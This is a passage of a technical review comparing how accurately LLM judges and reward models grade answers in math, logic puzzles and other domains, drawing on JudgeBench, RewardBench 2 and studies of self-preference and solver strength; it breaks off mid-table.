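*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) presents a family of open reasoning models from Nvidia and compares the largest, LN-Ultra, with o3-mini at high effort. LN-Ultra judges one more math pair correctly, 50 to 49, but eight fewer reasoning pairs, 80 to 88. The math result is effectively a tie, so o3-mini is the safer choice for someone who grades both kinds of answer.

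Other papers train models specifically to judge answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains reward models on different parts of a large human preference dataset, and some of these models write a critique before giving a score. *RLBFF* (2025) trains a judge to check one stated principle at a time, such as accuracy or clarity. Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, reward a judge only when its verdict is correct, and the reward is larger when its reasons also match those of human annotators.

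| Judge | Source | Math | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | Tan and colleagues | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| LN-Ultra | *Llama-Nemotron* | 89.3% | 81.6% |
| Critique-writing reward model, English data, 32 runs | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 92.9% | 79.6% |
| Critique-writing reward model, all data, 32 runs | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Principle-based judge (Qwen3-32B) | *RLBFF* | 85.7% | 85.7% |
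| Judge trained on reasons (Qwen3-14B) | Wang and colleagues | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| Judge trained on reasons (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | Wang and colleagues | 82.1% | 89.8% |

The judge with the highest math score, 52 of 56 pairs, has the lowest reasoning score in the table. But the math scores range only from 46 to 52 correct pairs, so a few lucky verdicts could change most of the math rankings.

The two judges from Wang and colleagues give the most direct comparison, because the same team trained and tested them in the same way. On JudgeBench, the smaller judge leads by five pairs in math and trails by three in reasoning. Its lead differs by 12 points between the two domains, with a standard error of about 8 if we treat the samples as independent. When the team rewarded only correct verdicts, the larger model led in both domains. Adding a reward for good reasons raised the smaller model's math score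 from 78.6% to 91.1% and left the larger model's at 82.1%. On RM-Bench's math questions, the judges trained with both rewards scored almost the same, at 95.7% and 95.5%. The smaller model's advantage in math may therefore be specific to JudgeBench's 56 math pairs or due to chance.

Training data can also change which of two judges does better in each domain. *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes two score-only reward models that started from the same Llama model. One was trained on preferences for science and math questions, the other on preferences for programming questions. The programming-trained model did better in math, 83.9% to 75.0%, and the science-and-math model did better in reasoning, 75.5% to 69.4%. Training on math is therefore a poor guide to which judge will grade math better, though these gaps too are only five or six pairs.

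A ranking based on single runs may also not hold when scores are averaged over many runs. When each of the two critique-writing models in the table ran once, the one trained on all the data led in both domains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also averaged the scores from 32 runs of each model. The model trained on all the data rose by 10 points in reasoning and stayed the same in math, while the English model gained 8 to 9 points in each domain. The English model then led in math but still trailed in reasoning.

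### Scores copied from one paper to another

Comparisons across papers are less reliable than comparisons within one. Wang and colleagues list a reasoning score of 80.6%, taken from an earlier paper, for RM-R1, a judge built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *RLBFF* reports 66.3% for the same judge. This 14-point difference is larger than Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o.

The scoring rule is one possible cause. *RLBFF* reports order-consistent accuracy for pairwise judges. In that paper, another judge, RewardAnything-8B, had an overall accuracy of 77.1% with the correct answer first, 65.1% with it second, and 62.6% when both verdicts had to be right. A team that used only the first order would have reported a score more than 14 points higher than a team that used both. The copied math score for RM-R1, 88.1%, also suggests a different method. No single run on 56 pairs can produce that score,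 since 49 correct pairs give 87.5% and 50 give 89.3%.

Wang and colleagues list four category scores for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update released in May 2025, but all four match the scores Tan and colleagues had already published for the original R1. The row is probably mislabeled and describes the older model, so it isn't evidence about the newer one.

Overall scores depend on how a paper averages the categories. An average over all JudgeBench pairs gives knowledge a weight of 44% and math only 16%, while an average of the four category scores weights them equally. Wang and colleagues' table lists their larger judge at 82.0% and a rival, GRAM-R², at 81.0%, but the first number is an average over pairs and the second an average over categories. Averaging over pairs for both raises GRAM-R² to 84.9% and puts it ahead. For a user who only wants to grade math or logic puzzles, the score for that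 category is more useful than either average.

The general-purpose models in these JudgeBench tables date from early 2025 or before. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tests some newer ones on Hard2Verify, where the judge must find flawed steps in solutions to difficult math problems. On a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Strong reasoning models thus still differed widely as judges of hard math in 2026. These scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 would keep its lead on logic puzzles.

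### Stronger evidence from RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has a larger math set, with 183 questions, and gives better evidence that judges can swap ranks between domains. However, it has no domain for logic puzzles, so math has to be compared with another domain.

Malik and colleagues took the math questions from people's conversations with chatbots. Each question comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. They used majority voting among model answers to find likely correct ones, then checked every question by hand. They tried two prompts for each general-purpose judge, one to pick the best of the four answers and one to rate each answer, and reported the better result.

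| Judge (results of 2025) | Math | Factuality | Focus | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 84.6% | 98.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 67.4% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% | 76.5% |

Factuality measures whether a judge can spot false statements, and focus measures whether it prefers an answer that stays on topic. A small Skywork reward model leads overall but trails Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in math by 12 points, with a standard error of about 4 points.

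Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 also change places, although both are general-purpose models. A swap between a reward model and a general-purpose model might be less surprising, because the two work differently. Gemini leads by 15 points in math (standard error about 4), and Opus leads by 7 in factuality (standard error under 3). The lead therefore changes by 22 points, or more than four and a half standard errors. That is enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for every pair of the 21 judges in Malik and colleagues' table and every pair of the six domains. Opus's lead in factuality would not pass such a correction by itself, so there is stronger evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the domain than that they change places.

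Opus's lead in factuality also depends on labels from other models. Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and kept the answers on which the models agreed. If Opus shares more of those models' errors than Gemini does, it could score higher without being better at spotting falsehoods. The math labels were checked by hand, so they are less prone to this problem.

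*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds a similar pattern for long answers. Reward models that output only a score do best on most of its tasks, but most of these models reach only about 70% on math reasoning, where judges that write out their reasoning do better. Among the small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, results differ by model family. Qwen 2.5 judges score above 90% in math but below 65% in general reasoning.

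## Why a judge is stronger in one domain: solving ability and ease of checking

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in math but lower on logic puzzles. Luck may explain part of that difference, but judges would be uneven across domains even in a perfect test, for two reasons. First, a judge that can solve a problem can compare the solver's answer with its own, and few models solve every kind of problem equally well. Second, some answers take much less work to check than to find, so a judge may grade them well without being able to solve the problem.

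### Judges that solve the problem first

Tan and colleagues had four of their judges answer the JudgeBench questions as well as grade the pairs. In the table, the number before each arrow is the share of questions the model solved, and the number after the arrow is the model's order-consistent accuracy as a judge.

| Model (2024) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 → 50.6% | 53.1 → 54.1% | 58.9 → 75.0% | 73.8 → 59.5% |
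| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 → 62.3% | 62.2 → 66.3% | 60.7 → 66.1% | 88.1 → 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 48.1 → 55.8% | 63.3 → 54.1% | 67.9 → 69.6% | 66.7 → 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 → 49.4% | 42.9 → 42.9% | 37.5 → 64.3% | 64.3 → 26.2% |

The Llama row differs from the published one, which gives solving scores of 67.86% for reasoning and 63.27% for math. Those two scores seem to be swapped. 67.86% is 38 of the 56 math questions, and 63.27% is 62 of the 98 reasoning questions, but neither percentage matches a whole number of questions in the other domain. After the correction, Llama's math judging score is only 2 points above its solving score, a difference of one question, instead of 6 points. The evidence for Tan and colleagues' observation that models judge math better than they solve it therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o and Gemini.

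Judging and solving scores aren't directly comparable, because a judge can be right by luck more easily than a solver can. Suppose a judge gets every pair right when it can solve the question, and otherwise guesses at random in each order, getting both orders right a quarter of the time. GPT-4o would then score 69% in math, 65% in reasoning and 80% in coding. It actually scored 75%, 54% and 60%. Averaged over the four models, the actual scores are 2 points above this estimate in math, 12 below it in reasoning and 30 below it in coding. The estimate is generous in every domain, since a model that solves a question once may fail on the next try. These judges seem to have made better use of their solving ability in math than elsewhere.

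These judges may do worst on coding because they have no short answer to compare with their own. Two correct programs can look entirely different, and the judges couldn't run them. But in early 2025, o3-mini at its high effort setting judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

Solving ability explains why Sonnet judges logic puzzles better than GPT-4o, but not why GPT-4o judges math better. Sonnet solved 61 of the 98 logic puzzles and GPT-4o solved 52, a gap that roughly matches Sonnet's lead as a judge of those puzzles. In math, Sonnet solved 34 questions and GPT-4o solved 33, yet GPT-4o judged five more pairs correctly, though that lead could easily be due to chance.

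Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, counted how often a judge picked the wrong answer of a pair even though it had solved the question when asked directly. In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 and y = 7 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B got 10 when it solved the problem, but as a judge it praised an answer of 4 and criticized the correct one.

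Among the problems they had solved themselves, all eight small judges that Sun and colleagues compared failed most often on GPQA's science questions, and nearly all failed least often on math. The plain Qwen2.5-7B failed on 33.7% of the problems it had solved from MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 44.5% of those from GPQA. A version of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output failed on 15.3% and 47.2%. Guessing would fail 50% of the time, so solving a GPQA question hardly helped this second judge grade answers to it. Part of the contrast probably comes from GPQA's format, because a small model choosing among four options will pick some correct letters without knowing why they are correct.

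Training a judge to solve problems better is not enough to close this gap. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before its verdict. Rewarding only correct solutions raised the average failure rate on solved problems from 37.3% to 44.5%. Rewarding only correct verdicts instead lowered it to 30.4%, and rewarding both lowered it to 21.1%. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) similarly reports that models do not become reliable checkers of their own answers just by becoming better solvers.

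### Answers that take less work to check than to find

However hard a Sudoku puzzle was to solve, a judge can verify the completed grid with 27 simple checks, one for each row, column and box, and then check that the given digits are unchanged. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each of which needs at least one true part. A judge can check a proposed assignment of true and false values in one pass through the list, but finding an assignment that works may require searching many of the 2ⁿ ways to set n variables.

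A judge can check a solution to an equation by substituting it in, without solving the equation itself, which is one reason to expect judges to do well in math. But this doesn't work for all of math. Substitution shows that 7 solves x² − 5x − 14 = 0, but not that it is the only positive solution. If the question asks for a probability, there is nothing to substitute the answer into, so the judge has to repeat the calculation. Factual questions seem even harder to check, since a judge that doesn't know a country's capital can't work out whether the solver named the right one.

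Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters by running 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers generated three of the benchmarks themselves, with 1,000 problems each on 3SAT, Sudoku and multiplying two matrices. The other six were GSM8K (school word problems), AIME (a high-school competition), CommonsenseQA, GPQA, and the science and social science parts of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

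Tasks that were easier to solve were generally easier to judge, but the nine benchmarks fell into two groups. On AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku, judges were more accurate than the solvers' success rates would suggest, and verifier gains were higher. On GPQA, both parts of MMLU, CommonsenseQA and matrix multiplication, judge accuracy relative to solver success and verifier gains were both lower. The pattern held whether judges graded their own answers, those of related models or those of unrelated ones. The first group included both math and logic puzzles, while the second included what Laddha and colleagues would call "general reasoning". The similarity between the Sudoku and AIME results suggests that the labels "math" and "reasoning" don't reflect a basic difference in how easily answers can be checked.

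Lu and colleagues explain the groups by how hard answers are to check. Solving Sudoku and 3SAT takes exponential time in general, while checking a solution takes polynomial time. Answering a factual question and checking the answer require the same knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but the puzzles were too small for the difference in computing time to matter much. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells out of 81, so a solver could fill in many of them by looking for the missing digit. The 3SAT formulas had two to eight variables and two to eight clauses. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables seven times out of eight, so it would satisfy eight such clauses about a third of the time. The puzzles do have a short list of explicit rules, though, which a judge can apply one by one without recalling any facts.

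#### Is there a shortcut for matrix products?

There is a fast way to check a matrix product, so Lu and colleagues are wrong to claim in general that checking one offers no shortcut. Their claim would explain why matrix multiplication fell into the group with lower gains. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that one can check whether C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B by choosing a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² steps, while multiplying the matrices the usual way takes about n³. If C is wrong, the comparison misses the error at most half the time, and repeating it with ten random vectors reduces that to less than one time in 1,000.

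A simple version would work even on the 4 × 4 matrices that Lu and colleagues used. Choosing a vector of ones amounts to checking the sum of each row. In an example that they print, the rows of B add up to 8, −1, −4 and 5, and the first row of A is 0, 1, 1, 4. The first row of the product must therefore add up to

0 × 8 + 1 × (−1) + 1 × (−4) + 4 × 5 = 15.

The correct row is 12, 17, −19, 5, which adds up to 15. If a solver wrote 6 instead of 5, the sum would be 16 and the judge could reject the row. Checking all four rows takes 16 multiplications instead of 64 and catches any single wrong entry, although two errors in the same row can cancel out.

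The remark may still fairly describe how the judges worked. A judge that doesn't use the shortcut has to recalculate all 16 entries and can make the same mistakes as the solver. How easy an answer is to check therefore depends partly on which methods the judge uses.

A judge may be stronger in one domain partly because it saw more examples of checking in that domain during training. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), models solved 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid and then filtered their own solutions. Some models improved their accuracy by 50% to 300%, much more than in math. Smaller models could fail to improve on Sudoku, even though most models improved on GSM8K, a set of math problems where checking is not obviously easier than solving. *Mind the Gap* suggests that most models had seen people check math during training but had rarely seen anyone check a Sudoku. This explanation came after the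 results, and the paper doesn't test it.

#### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

Lu and colleagues' claim that judging a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it is also too strong. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and when training continued on unrelated facts, they kept the ability to confirm it longer than the ability to produce it.

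Newer commercial models show the same gap. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4, at low reasoning effort, about NBA basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right final score 50% of the time, but when checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it had recalled half the scores and guessed on the rest, it would have averaged 75% on the two kinds of check. It averaged 84%, so it evidently recognized some scores that it couldn't recall.

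This advantage appears only for facts that a model has half learned. Models recall well-covered facts, such as recent S&P 500 closing prices, about as well as they check them, and they don't learn to do either for the most obscure facts. The altered scores may also have been easier to reject than a real solver's mistakes, which tend to be plausible. On the Billboard music charts, models had more trouble rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier than a random song from the top ten. A judge may therefore be especially likely to accept a factual answer that used to be true.

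### How difficulty and the solver change the result

Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what makes judging hard, because they varied the problem, the solver and the judge separately. They used 12 benchmarks in three domains, with 2,347 math problems from eight sets, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 natural language reasoning questions from ReClor, FOLIO and GPQA Diamond. The same 15 models served as solvers and judges. They were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

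Zhou and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the average success rate of all 15 models, so 0.9 means an easy problem and 0.1 a hard one.

#### Hard problems make judges reject correct answers

In all three domains, judges accepted a larger share of correct answers as problems got easier. Their true negative rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that judges tend to produce their own answer and compare it with the one they are grading, and their own answer is more often wrong on hard problems.

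One example is a probability question that the models solved only 7.5% of the time. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The two bags end up the same if Bob picks one of the two balls in the color Alice moved, which has a probability of 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as judge, counted only one of those two balls, arrived at 1/5 and rejected a correct answer.

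To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for solving mistakes in GPT-4o's explanations. It found one in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer to a hard problem. So wrong solutions are a major cause of wrong rejections, but the other 60% or so of these rejections must have another cause or contain mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

On hard reasoning problems, judges did worse than chance, with a balanced accuracy below 0.5. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge solves a multiple-choice question with probability s and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If there are k options and wrong answers are spread evenly, then

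TPR = s and TNR = 1 − (1 − s)/(k − 1).

The judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the solver, which is more likely when there are few options. For example, a judge that solves 10% of the problems in each case would have a balanced accuracy of 0.33 with FOLIO's three options ("yes", "no" and "uncertain"), 0.50 with MMLU-Pro's ten options, and close to 0.55 on math problems with countless possible wrong answers.

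The formula also shows that balanced accuracy falls below 0.5 exactly when s is less than 1/k, meaning the judge answers correctly less often than someone guessing at random. Zhou and colleagues found the problem on questions with a difficulty score below 0.3. For a question with three options, 0.3 is below the guessing rate of one in three, so these questions tend to mislead models.

In one such FOLIO question, the premises include that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, and the task is to decide whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because none of the premises rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B answered "no", as most people would, and rejected a correct answer.

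#### Strong solvers make errors that judges miss

Judges accept many wrong answers to math problems, especially from strong solvers. If they only compared each answer with their own, they would reject nearly all the wrong ones, because two models rarely make the same mistake by chance. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In all three domains, nearly all judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the solver was stronger. Their acceptance of correct answers changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and rising slightly with stronger solvers.

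Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the weaker solvers' errors didn't simply come from easier problems. They attribute the decline to the kind of error. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A judge can catch that contradiction without knowing that the answer is 13/18. GPT-4.1-mini checked a sample of wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers, and found fewer of them in the work of stronger solvers. Some of the remaining "errors" could also be correct solutions marked wrong because the benchmark's answer is faulty, and a good judge should accept those.

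The gap between the domains therefore depends on which model produced the answers. If a test's math answers come from a strong solver and its reasoning answers from a weak one, judges will seem worse at spotting math errors than they are. The solver can also change how two judges rank. On reasoning answers from the strongest solver examined, both GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen rejected more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers.

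Judges therefore help weak and middling solvers most. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. The same filter raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 93.8% to 95.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's own 95.2% as a solver. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens on average as a judge and 482 as a solver, but using it as a judge also required the 551 tokens Qwen3-4B wrote. Across whole domains, filtering by GPT-4o usually closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weaker solver and a stronger one.

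#### When a better solver is a better judge

When results are averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better judges in every domain, though the relationship was less linear in reasoning than in math and knowledge. Among problems of the same difficulty, the relationship can be much weaker.

| Difficulty of math problems | Solving ability | Balanced accuracy as judges |
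|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.2 to 0.3) | Qwen3-32B about 60%, Qwen2.5-72B about 40% | About 0.70 for both |
| Medium (0.4 to 0.5) | Qwen3-32B about 80%, another model about 50% | About 0.75 and 0.70 |
| Very easy (0.9 to 1.0) | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both near 100% | About 0.1 apart |

On medium problems, solving ability predicted judging accuracy well, with a correlation above 0.9. On very easy problems, all the stronger models could find the answer, so other skills separated them, such as noticing a subtle flaw in someone else's argument. On a wider set of hard problems (0.1 to 0.3), math judges leveled off at around 0.65, while better solvers had almost no advantage in knowledge and reasoning.

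Choosing a judge by its test scores as a solver therefore works best on problems of medium difficulty. For very easy or very hard problems, Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the judges directly. They did this on half of their problems and checked the choice on the other half. Balanced accuracy on the first half correctly showed that the cheaper Qwen2.5-7B could replace GPT-4o on the hardest problems, but not on somewhat easier ones.

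A user can estimate difficulty without knowing the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B answer each problem eight times and measured how much the answers disagreed. If pⱼ is the share of attempts that gave answer j, the estimate is

difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8,

which is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all eight differ. The results about accepting correct answers and about solving ability held with this estimate too.

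Most of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025 and write only a short explanation before their verdict. Zhou and colleagues also tested two judges that reason at length, versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. These also rejected more correct answers on hard problems and missed more errors by strong solvers, but they caught more wrong answers as problems got easier, which the other judges did not. The main trends in math also held for the much larger Qwen3-235B and with two other prompts, including one with an instruction to solve the problem first.

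### What the domain labels stand for

The labels "math" and "reasoning" partly stand in for how hard the problems are for the judge, how easily it can check an answer, and what its training covered. The labels should therefore predict a judge's accuracy poorly when a test differs from what is usual for its domain in these respects. A judge of competition math should do worse on a probability question than on a similarly hard equation whose solution it can check by substitution. A logic puzzle should be easier to grade if the solver has to give the complete solution. In the seating puzzle, the judge could then check the order "Tomas, Ruth, Ines, Omar" against each clue.

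Zhou and colleagues found that judges scored around 0.65 on hard math problems and below 0.5 on hard reasoning problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap between domains. The number of answer options explains some of the rest, and training probably does too. When Sun and colleagues trained their judge only on math pairs, its accuracy on questions with a correct answer rose from 56.7% to 62.8%, but its agreement with human preferences fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding knowledge questions and human preference data raised both scores, to 65.5% and 64.3%.

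Reward models are harder for this account to explain because they don't write out a solution. On JudgeBench's math pairs, a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.8%, while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.6% as a judge told to solve the problem first. The reward model would also score higher by guessing, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Training on preferences may have taught it to recognize signs of a correct solution without working one out.

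The account also doesn't explain why two models with the same solving ability can judge the same pairs so differently. Llama-3.1-405B solved 62 of JudgeBench's 98 logic puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 61, but Sonnet judged 65 of the pairs correctly and Llama only 53. Both models were given the same puzzles, answers and prompt. Chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, so chance remains a possible explanation. Otherwise, the difference must come from how each model gets from its own solution to a verdict, for instance how easily it is swayed by a well-written wrong answer or by the order of the two answers.

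## How the author of the answer changes the verdict

A judge's accuracy in a domain also depends on who wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more errors when the solver is strong. Judges can also be less accurate on their own answers, those of closely related models, and those written by people. A ranking of judges based on one solver's answers may therefore not hold for another's.

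### The same two judges on Claude's answers

GPT-4o wrote every answer in JudgeBench's 350 pairs. To find out whether this made GPT-4o a worse judge, Tan and colleagues built a second set in the same way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. It has 270 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 51 on reasoning, 34 on math and 31 on coding.

| Judge | GPT-4o's answers, 350 pairs | Sonnet's answers, 270 pairs |
|---|---|---|
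| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o's lead | −7.7 points | +9.1 points |

Each judge grades its own answers less well than the other judge does. GPT-4o's lead changes by 16.8 points depending on which model wrote the answers, with a standard error of just under 6, so z is about 3. The change in its lead between math and reasoning had a z of only 1.9. The evidence that the ranking of these two judges depends on the author is therefore stronger than the evidence that it depends on the domain.

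The second set has a larger share of knowledge questions, but this has little effect on the results. If both judges had kept their old accuracy in each category, the new mix would have lowered Sonnet's overall accuracy by half a point and GPT-4o's by about one point.

Favoritism can't explain Sonnet's drop either, because the same model wrote both answers in each pair. The likely cause is the choice of questions. As in the first set, Tan and colleagues kept only questions that the model writing the answers had answered inconsistently. Sonnet therefore has trouble with every question in the second set, while some may be easy for GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues also suspect that Sonnet's pairs are harder in general, since GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than on its own.

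This complicates the comparison between math and reasoning, because GPT-4o had a handicap in both domains of the main set. It still led Sonnet in math, but the handicap may partly explain its deficit on logic puzzles. The second set is too small to settle the question. With 34 math pairs, the difference between two judges has a standard error of about 12 points.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

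Self-preference is a judge's tendency to pick its own answer over another model's. Some of it is justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from harmful self-preference. They had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of the same seven solvers on competition math (MATH500), exam questions (MMLU) and coding.

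When exactly one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own math answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen still chose that answer 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on MMLU. Its accuracy could be high despite this preference because its own answer was rarely the wrong one.

A judge that picks its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favoring itself. Suppose a model solves the seating puzzle, skips the last clue and answers "Ines". As a judge, it may skip the same clue again and prefer "Ines" to "Ruth", whoever wrote the two answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the difference as self-preference:

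excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

They applied this control to the experiments of four earlier papers, including Chen and colleagues', with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

The table shows part of their results. The number before each arrow is the average probability that the judge picks its own inferior answer, and the number after the arrow is the excess in percentage points.

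| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% → 9.4 | 52.8% → 10.3 | 38.4% → 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% → −4.7 | 35.5% → 0.3 | 37.6% → 9.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8% → −1.6 | 33.9% → −5.9 | 28.9% → 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% → 20.0 | 62.0% → 19.3 | not tested |

(Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% in math is well below the 86% that Chen and colleagues found. Roytburg and colleagues ran the experiment again, measured probabilities instead of final verdicts, and had only 20 wrong math answers from this model.)

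Across the 11 judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on both sets, the excess averages about 2 points on MATH500 and 7 points on MMLU. It is statistically significant for two judges on MATH500 and seven on MMLU. Some of that difference is due to sample size, because each judge had fewer wrong answers on MATH500. For Qwen2.5-72B, the excess is the same on both sets.

All three judges tested on TruthfulQA, which Laddha and colleagues count as general reasoning, show an excess of 9 to 12 points. Two of them show none in math. A test that includes a judge's own answers could therefore understate the judge's accuracy more in "reasoning" than in math. The TruthfulQA result is less certain because three other models decided by majority vote which answer was better. None of these sets contains logic puzzles.

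It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the harmful kind. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with their control in place, and self-preference often rose in Qwen judges.

Newer models still show self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in every judge it tested on medical answers, but the size of the preference depended on how it was measured. One GPT judge, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers, even though it had the most negative bias of any judge when scoring its own answers. Two Qwen judges ranked their own answers above only 30.2% and 18.8% of competing answers, but they still showed self-preference because outside judges ranked those answers even lower.

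### Answers from the judge's relatives

Lu and colleagues had judges grade their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Judges that were better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their families, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when judges graded their own answers and largest when they graded answers from other families. Better solvers gained no more from grading their own answers than weaker ones did.

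To test whether resemblance itself matters, Lu and colleagues took the three smallest models from each of four families. This gave 24 pairs of solver and judge within families and 108 across them. A separate model converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content. The similarity of solver S and judge V is the average, over all problems, of

cos θ = (e_S · e_V) / (|e_S| |e_V|),

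where e_S and e_V are the embeddings of their solutions to the same problem. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.

Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. When the judge and solver came from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose, but gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from similar solvers when Lu and colleagues instead measured similarity by the probability that the judge assigns to the solver's text.

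Lu and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to trust reasoning like their own. But similar models may simply make the same mistakes, such as missing the same clue in a puzzle. Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that shared difficulty with the question matters more than who wrote the answer.

Reasoning training widened the gap between how well models judge their own answers and how well they judge answers from other families. Lu and colleagues compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions trained further, largely in reasoning. The training made both families better at solving problems, especially Qwen3. But when the trained models judged their own answers, they accepted more wrong ones and had lower verifier gains. Qwen3 also got worse at grading answers from other models in its family. Both families got better at grading answers from other families, and Qwen3 improved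 more.

One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has often already checked its answer once and missed the errors that remain, so a second check may catch few of them.

These comparisons probably overstate the advantage of a judge from another family. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models are among the best solvers in the study, so when they grade other families, they often grade weaker models. Weaker models make more obvious errors and leave more room for improvement. A judge can add at most 10 points to a solver that is right 90% of the time, but up to 50 to one that is right half the time. The link with similarity may have the same cause if models of similar skill write similar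 solutions. The families also overlap, since the "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

### Verdicts that follow the solver's general quality

Judges may also favor answers from generally stronger models. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used eight open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and judges. They formed all 36 pairings of solvers, including each model with itself, and showed the judge two solutions to the same problem. The judge had to decide whether both, neither, only the first, or only the second was correct. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

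The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) and the two hardest levels of MATH. In the table, the first number is a judge's accuracy on all pairs, and the second is its accuracy on pairs with exactly one correct answer.

| Judge | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
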